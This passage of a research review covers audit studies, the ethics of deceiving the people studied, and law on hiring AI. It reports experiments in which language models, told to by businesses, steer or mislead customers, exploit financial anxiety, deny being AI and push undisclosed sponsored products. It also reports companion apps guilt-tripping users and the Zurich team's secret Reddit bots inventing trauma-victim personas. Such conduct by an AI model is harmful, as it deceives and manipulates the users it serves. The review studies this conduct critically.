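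Other tests are closer to ordinary business. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions they had written, such as whether an airline passenger should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each model recommended without a sales goal, then told the model to get the customer to choose the other one. Among nine openly available models, the share of replies that steered customers towards that option rose from 13.9 to 54.1 percent. Google's Gemini models complied in about nine out of ten replies, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in at most 2.1 percent.

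Jiang and colleagues also changed one sentence about the customer. The sales goal made the nine models use the customer's situation as a reason to accept the company's option more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when customers wrote that money was tight than when they wrote that it was no issue. Anxiety had a similar effect, of 6.7 points. However, the models used this tactic 3.4 points less often with customers who admitted to knowing little than with those who claimed some knowledge. The study measured steering, which need not involve a false statement.

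These experiments show that many models will mislead people when instructed to, and that people often believe them. The experiments can't show how often this happens to ordinary users, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. Suppose shops use a chatbot that, when told to mislead customers, does so in half of its conversations. If all shops are equally busy, the chatbot will mislead customers in 0.25 percent of conversations when one shop in 200 gives that instruction, and in 10 percent when one shop in five does. A model may also behave differently in an experiment if it recognises the scenario as a test.

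*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 10,101 people. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so researchers cannot work out how much harm a chatbot does just by counting its attempts at manipulation.

### A field test with known answers

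In a field test, testers would pose as customers and talk to chatbots that businesses already use. They would ask questions they know the true answers to, choosing ones where a false answer would benefit the business.

For example, a tester could ask a shop that sells a monitor and a $40 adapter whether the monitor needs the adapter to connect to a certain laptop. The researchers have already checked that it doesn't. In a random half of the messages, the tester mentions already owning the adapter. The true answer is no in both versions, but the shop can make a sale only if the customer doesn't have the adapter.

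A chatbot with wrong information, or one that recommends adapters out of caution, should give the false answer about equally often in both versions. If it gives the false answer more often when the shop could make a sale, random error can't explain the difference. The testers would also randomise how expert they seem, with half writing like someone who knows little about computers and half using technical terms correctly.

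The following numbers are invented. They show the share of false answers when testers ask 2,000 questions, 500 in each version.

| Tester appears to be | Shop could make a sale | Customer already owns the adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| An expert | 7% | 5% | 2 points |
| Both together | 9.5% | 5% | 4.5 points |

Treating the answers as independent, the 95 percent interval for the overall gap of 4.5 points runs from 2.2 to 6.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The extra effect on novices is

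$$(12-5)-(7-5)=5\text{ points}$$

with a much wider interval, from 0.5 to 9.5. Jiang and colleagues used the same calculation for their customers, and their result for people with little knowledge suggests that the difference could also run the other way. As in other audits, a claim about online shops in general would require testing many of them.

The comparison shows that chatbots give more false answers when a sale is possible, but not which answers are false for that reason. In this example, chatbots gave 95 false answers when a sale was possible, and about 50 of those would have occurred anyway. Reading the transcripts would not reliably identify the other 45 or so. Jiang and colleagues asked two people to judge whether a company's goal lay behind individual sales pitches. When the model had instructions to hide the goal, one person was right only 56 percent of the time and the other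 66 percent.

Researchers also could not tell from a gap alone what caused it. The shop may have told the chatbot to sell adapters, or the model may have learned from sales conversations to recommend a purchase whenever one is possible. The definition based on who benefits covers both cases, but a regulator who wanted to prove intent would need the shop's instructions to the chatbot.

The design can also miss deception. If the shop's product data falsely states that everyone needs the adapter, both versions will produce many false answers, with no gap between them. Researchers can check for this by asking equal numbers of questions where an error would help the shop and where an error would hurt it. If 30 of 40 errors help the shop, chance is again an unlikely explanation. A chatbot that tends to agree with customers could also hide a gap by telling people who own the adapter that they need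 it.

Coders should judge the answers without knowing which version the tester sent, so the researchers would have to remove any mention of the customer's adapter or expertise. Because true statements can mislead, the coders should record both whether each sentence is true and what a reasonable customer would believe after reading the answer. They will probably agree less often about the customer's belief. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, two annotators agreed closely on whether a reply steered the customer (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69).

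Outsiders can vary what a business stands to gain from a customer, but they can't change the instructions it gives its chatbot. They could instead build a copy of the chatbot and test it with and without a sales goal in its instructions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy may not behave like the original and recommends comparing the two with at least a small manual test.

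### How close existing tests come

No published study seems to have combined a chatbot in real use, questions with known answers and a randomly varied incentive, though several have included some of these elements.

A researcher who knows that software is replying can check whether it answers questions about its identity truthfully. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" When their instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models almost always disclosed that they were AI. When the instructions gave them a human name and age, most did so less than half the time. When told never to say they were AI, all six disclosed it in under 1.5 percent of replies.

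In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models how they had acquired their expertise. They acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2 percent when told to act as a professional such as a neurosurgeon or financial adviser. Some described medical school and surgical training. Telling models acting as neurosurgeons to answer honestly about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 percent.

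Like the other laboratory tests, neither study measures how often businesses' chatbots pretend to be people. In a field test, a support agent who claims to be human may be telling the truth, so testers would need the company to confirm who was replying, or would have to test only services known to be fully automated.

Companies may have a strong reason to hide from customers that they are talking to a chatbot. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent.

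The best evidence on undisclosed advertising comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 61.2 percent of the time with a chatbot told to promote them. Only 22.3 percent of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. When the researchers added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 percent of the chatbot's users still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance.

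GPT-5.2 was one of the five models in that experiment, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. A model that usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories may therefore still push a sponsor's product without telling the customer. The experiment did not measure whether the chatbots made false statements about the books.

The wording of a tester's request can also affect the result. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models handle conflicts between a company's interests and a user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated their four experiments on twelve models and found that a short added request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except for harmful products. A careful tester who asks for a neutral comparison could therefore miss steering that ordinary customers encounter.

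Real advertising systems are harder to examine. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, clearly labelled and separate from the answers. Outsiders could check that separation with an advertiser's help. The advertiser would buy advertisements on randomly chosen days, and testers would ask ChatGPT for recommendations every day. If the answers themselves favoured the brand more on the paid days, the payment would be influencing them.

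In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps in actual use. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user talking. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that sold no premium extras, never did. This fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but the apps differ in many other ways, and their business models were not randomly assigned. The researchers also coded the replies for manipulation, not for false statements.

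Tannenbaum's study comes closest to measuring false claims in ordinary use. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different kinds of service, including a sales chatbot from the company he runs and one running on GPT-5.2. Auditors who did not know which service they were judging found unsupported product or policy claims in 0.15 percent of his chatbot's messages and 0.56 percent of the other's. Tannenbaum reports no independent statistical review. Both chatbots also had a filter that checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so chatbots with weaker checks may make more unsupported claims.

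If 0.56 percent of a chatbot's messages are deceptive and it writes three messages per conversation, about one conversation in 60 will include deception. At that rate, testers would need about 4,200 messages for each version to detect a doubling. They could use fewer if they chose questions where a false answer would bring an advantage, but the rate would no longer describe ordinary conversations.

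A company that already randomises its visitors could run the missing experiment by also telling its chatbot to favour high-margin products for a random half of customers and to advise the rest neutrally. Outside coders could then check the answers without knowing which instruction the chatbot had received. Comparing returns and complaints between the two groups would also begin to show how much the false answers harm customers.

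## Consent, costs to recipients, and the law

An audit study works only if recipients don't know about it, so researchers can't ask for their consent beforehand. Research on people normally requires consent, and researchers, ethics committees and the public disagree about when an exception is justified.

### Why researchers don't ask first

Discrimination is often illegal, so people who discriminate have good reason to hide it and may stop while someone is watching. In a field experiment with US state legislative offices, Landgrave (2021), in *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, found that the offices discriminated against Hispanics, but less when they believed their behaviour would become public. An office that had agreed to take part in a study would have a similar reason to behave well.

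After British members of parliament complained about emails from invented constituents, Gaddis, Charles Crabtree and nine colleagues defended the practice in Times Higher Education, arguing that without audit studies we would understand much less about discrimination. A further defence is that employers and officials already have a duty to treat people equally, and a test only checks whether they meet it. But they owe that duty to applicants and constituents, and it does not entitle researchers to their time.

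Kessler and colleagues object that employers waste time evaluating fake résumés and pursuing candidates who don't exist. If the fakes differ systematically from real résumés, employers may also become wary of real jobseekers whose résumés look similar. They cite a count of 90 résumé studies of labour market discrimination between 2005 and 2016, many of them run on the same job boards. Each study may do little harm, but an ethics committee that reviews one proposal at a time can easily overlook their combined harm.

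Many people dislike being studied without their consent, whatever the burden on them. For *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato surveyed members of the public and scholars, who judged two hypothetical experiments with randomly varied features. Both groups reacted negatively to deception and lack of consent, especially when the research had no clearly good purpose. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent.

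### Paying for the time, or deceiving less

In *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, Butler and Desposato (2022) would require researchers to donate time or money to the communities a study may affect. Researchers would register the donation in advance and show evidence of it when they publish. Butler and Desposato expect the expense to discourage studies that are too large or not worth doing.

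Kreps and Kriner, for example, sent legislators 32,398 letters, and offices answered about 16 percent. If reading a letter takes two minutes and answering it takes another ten, the experiment used nearly 2,000 hours of other people's time, or about 17 minutes per legislator. At $25 an hour, the donation would be about $49,000. Researchers who had to find that much money would think harder about whether they needed every letter, even though the time per legislator is small. The donation would not necessarily reach the staff who lost the time, though, and it could not compensate a real applicant who missed an interview, because nobody knows who that applicant was.

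Crabtree and Dhima (2022), in *Auditing ethics*, propose weighing a study's costs against its benefits and comparing both with those of other ways to study discrimination. A survey that deceives nobody isn't a better choice if employers who discriminate deny it. This comparison helps researchers choose between designs, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent, because the recipients bear the costs while most of the benefits go to other people.

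Researchers can also use less deception. Landgrave distinguishes between deception about who is writing, about what they are doing and about why, and notes that audits usually involve all three and also ask offices for unnecessary work. His experiment kept deception to a minimum and still detected discrimination. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents*, which describes the British study that used real constituents' letters, asks journals to make researchers justify each form of deception in detail, and ethics boards to demand stronger reasons for fake identities.

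Kessler and colleagues avoid fake applicants by using incentivised résumé rating, in which employers rate résumés they know are invented and receive real candidates in return. Each employer recruiting at the University of Pennsylvania rated 40 invented résumés, which took a median of about 30 minutes. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten real graduating students and sent their résumés to the employer. The employers got no other payment, so they had a reason to take part only if they wanted the candidates, and careless ratings would have brought them worse ones.

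The method also reaches employers that ignore unsolicited applications, and a ten-point rating contains more information than a callback. But a rating is not a step in hiring, and employers may read an invented résumé less carefully than a real one. An attempt to repeat the study at the University of Pittsburgh produced much weaker estimates, because many employers there required particular degrees and immediately ruled out a large share of the résumés.

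Incentivised rating is less convincing as a test for racial discrimination. The researchers did not use employers' preferences about race or gender when they chose the real candidates, so an employer gained nothing by revealing such a preference. The employers also knew that researchers would use their anonymised answers, although the invitation presented the research as secondary. Landgrave's finding about publicity suggests that some employers would behave better than usual. The method is therefore a good substitute for an audit when studying preferences about grades or internships, but a weaker one when studying illegal behaviour.

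### Secret AI accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known dispute about consent in AI research concerns an experiment on persuasion rather than discrimination. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

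The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalised replies, a language model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose one by knockout. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

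The team started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The Decoder counted 1,783 comments from the accounts in all. In *META*, the forum's moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025), found accounts that invented personal histories, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

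The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and apologised for breaking the rule. They argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April 2025, and wrote that they would have refused permission. They also wrote that the ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

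Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought it had harmed the forum, because users could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". Zurich's data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

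The university at first defended the project. Its ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the commission had advised the team beforehand to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. That advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

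The material is still in use. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics in 1,532 of the comments. The people the accounts replied to did not consent to the experiment or the later analysis.

The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), sets four conditions for research without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be impossible to answer by any other method, the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the research, and researchers must tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, which in the Reddit study meant the moderators. Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist alone probably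 took the study out of the low-risk category.

It is harder to judge whether another method existed. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show how a poster would have responded to a new argument. The later experiment by Velez and colleagues is a better alternative because its participants had consented in general terms, though it still can't reproduce an encounter with a stranger on a forum.

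The study produced less knowledge than the draft suggests. The draft's main result is that the AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human comments replying directly to the post | 2.7% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |

But the researchers randomised only which kind of AI reply a post received. The human comments came from whoever chose to write, so the comparison between AI and people was not randomised. The AI could also invent a relevant life story whenever one would help. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because people had since deleted the rest. If posters who disliked a reply were more likely to delete the post, the remaining replies would make the AI look more successful than it was.

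The most intrusive part of the experiment was profiling people without their consent to test whether this made the AI more persuasive. The success rate was only 1.2 points higher with profiling than with generic replies. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the experiment couldn't show whether profiling helped.

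### A complaint about the Cornell letters

Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, complained about Kreps and Kriner's letters from invented constituents. In a newspaper column, *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (Erickson, 2023), he says that legislators tend to respond when a constituent has taken the time to write. Many state legislators have another job, and either share a few staff or have none. The column calls legislators victims of the study and says that Linville could not get the professors to answer his questions about it.

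Erickson wrongly states that AI generated all the messages, when students wrote many of them. A letter from an invented voter wastes the same amount of a legislator's time whether a student or GPT-3 wrote it, so Erickson's complaint applies to most correspondence studies of politicians, including those that involve no AI.

The column names only one legislator, Linville, so it can't show how many others objected. His complaint about unanswered questions is easy to address. Researchers who ask thousands of offices for a reply should set aside time to answer those that write back afterwards. Erickson wants a law to discourage activists from sending AI-written letters from fake constituents. Without an exception for research, such a law could also prohibit the experiments that measure how offices cope with these letters.

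Telling recipients afterwards that they were in a study is a partial remedy, but ethics boards disagree about how to do it. When researchers proposed the same experiment on politicians in several countries, the British and Danish boards required different kinds of disclosure. The Danish team withdrew because the disclosure its board required would have damaged the research too much.

### When the recipient is software

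A language model that reads an invented résumé loses no working time and cannot miss out on a better candidate. Some philosophers think AI systems could have interests of their own, but the usual objections to audits concern people, so whether those objections apply depends on who is using the model.

| Test | People deceived | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented application to an employer | Recruiters | Recruiters and rival applicants |
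| Invented application given directly to a model | None | The auditor, who pays for the computing |
| Invented application to an employer that uses AI screening | Any recruiter who sees the result | Recruiters, and real applicants ranked below it |
| Invented applicants for a job the auditor posted on a hiring platform | The platform's staff, if they don't know of the test | The platform, and any real jobseeker who applies |

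An audit that seems to deceive only an algorithm can still harm real applicants. If the software ranks an invented candidate tenth and the recruiter interviews the top ten, a real candidate loses a place. If the employer trains its software on past applications, the invented ones may also affect later applicants. Auditors can avoid both problems by asking the employer for a test copy of the system, but the employer will then know about the audit in advance.

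Lying to a model can also harm people directly. In its profiling instructions, which 404 Media published, the Zurich team falsely claimed that the Reddit users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about privacy. Models sometimes refuse requests that seem to invade someone's privacy, and the false claim may have prevented a refusal. This wronged the users, whose personal details the model then inferred.

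### When a tester can sue

Researchers usually publish averages, but civil rights groups also use testers to bring lawsuits. To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a real injury of their own. A tester who asks about an apartment without intending to rent it might seem to have no such injury.

The Supreme Court rejected that view for housing in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, and was told that none were available. Kent Willis, a white tester, was told that there were vacancies. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person," because of race, that an available home is unavailable. The Court reasoned that the Act gives everyone a right to truthful information, and that the lie injured Coleman even if she expected it and did not intend to rent. Willis had received the truth,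 so he could not sue on this ground.

Employment law has no equally clear rule. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against testers whom an employment agency had turned away, partly because they had not shown that they were likely to be treated the same way again. In 2000, in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services*, the appeals court in Chicago allowed two Black testers to sue under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. It did not let them sue under an older civil rights law that protects the right to make contracts, because they had not wanted the jobs. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. It agreed to hear a related case about a tester of hotel websites, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding whether she had standing to sue.

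These rulings protect real people. An invented applicant has no rights, so a correspondence study can provide evidence for a lawsuit but not a plaintiff. A real person who asks a landlord's chatbot about a vacancy and gets a false answer because of race is in a similar position to Coleman. The injury in *Havens* was the false information itself, so the landlord might not avoid liability by arguing that software made the mistake.

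### Fake accounts and access to data

Testing a website often requires accounts with false details, which many sites' terms of service forbid. US researchers long worried that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2016 a group of researchers challenged the law in the case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated.

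In 2020 the judge ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms would not break the law. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced the threat they had sued over. A year later the Supreme Court read the same law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether a contract can set the limits of authorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites would not by itself justify federal charges.

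Prosecution is therefore unlikely, but the company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Reddit's demands against the Zurich team show that a platform may object even when a university has reviewed the research. Companies also gain some control over who audits them, since they can tolerate friendly researchers and enforce their terms against critics.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data for research on risks such as discrimination or harm to elections. Detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect in October 2025.

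This right would help answer questions that outside tests can't, such as how often a platform shows a job to women. It covers LinkedIn but not the screening software that an employer buys for its own vacancies. It would give AI auditors access to existing data, but it wouldn't permit them to create fake accounts or experiment on users.

### Required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit before an employer uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rates by race and sex instead of running paired tests, then reports an "impact ratio" for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, as in the four-fifths rule.

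For tools that give scores, the calculation uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The required audit measures adverse impact, and its result can differ from that of a paired test in either direction. Suppose a tool selects 30 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, so the impact ratio is 1. If the Black applicants are better qualified, and 35 percent of them would have passed under white-sounding names, a paired test would find a 5-point gap that the audit misses. The pymetrics records illustrate the opposite case, in which a paired test on names would miss adverse impact.

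The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. Employers can sometimes rely on data pooled from several companies, but pooling may hide differences between jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records.

Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, the comptroller reported in December 2025.

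Other governments have put more weight on the employer's responsibility. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. California's regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

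### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* may decide how far a software company is responsible for its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go forward on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed others to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

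The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to deny that request and break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the decisions. It says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI assessed them. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

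One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds because it relies on outcomes reported by the plaintiffs, and people join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down. The company says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But if the feature raised an employer's rejection rate from 90 to 95 percent, the rejected applicants at both kinds of employer would still all report rejection. Only the rejection rates among all applicants could show a difference.

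The plaintiffs also have a serious evidence problem. Workday says that the data they obtained contains no ages and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. An expert with access to the software could supply some of the missing evidence by running a paired test that varies the applicant's apparent age. But the result would describe the software as it runs now, under the settings the expert chose, while the proposed classes cover six years of applications to hundreds of employers.
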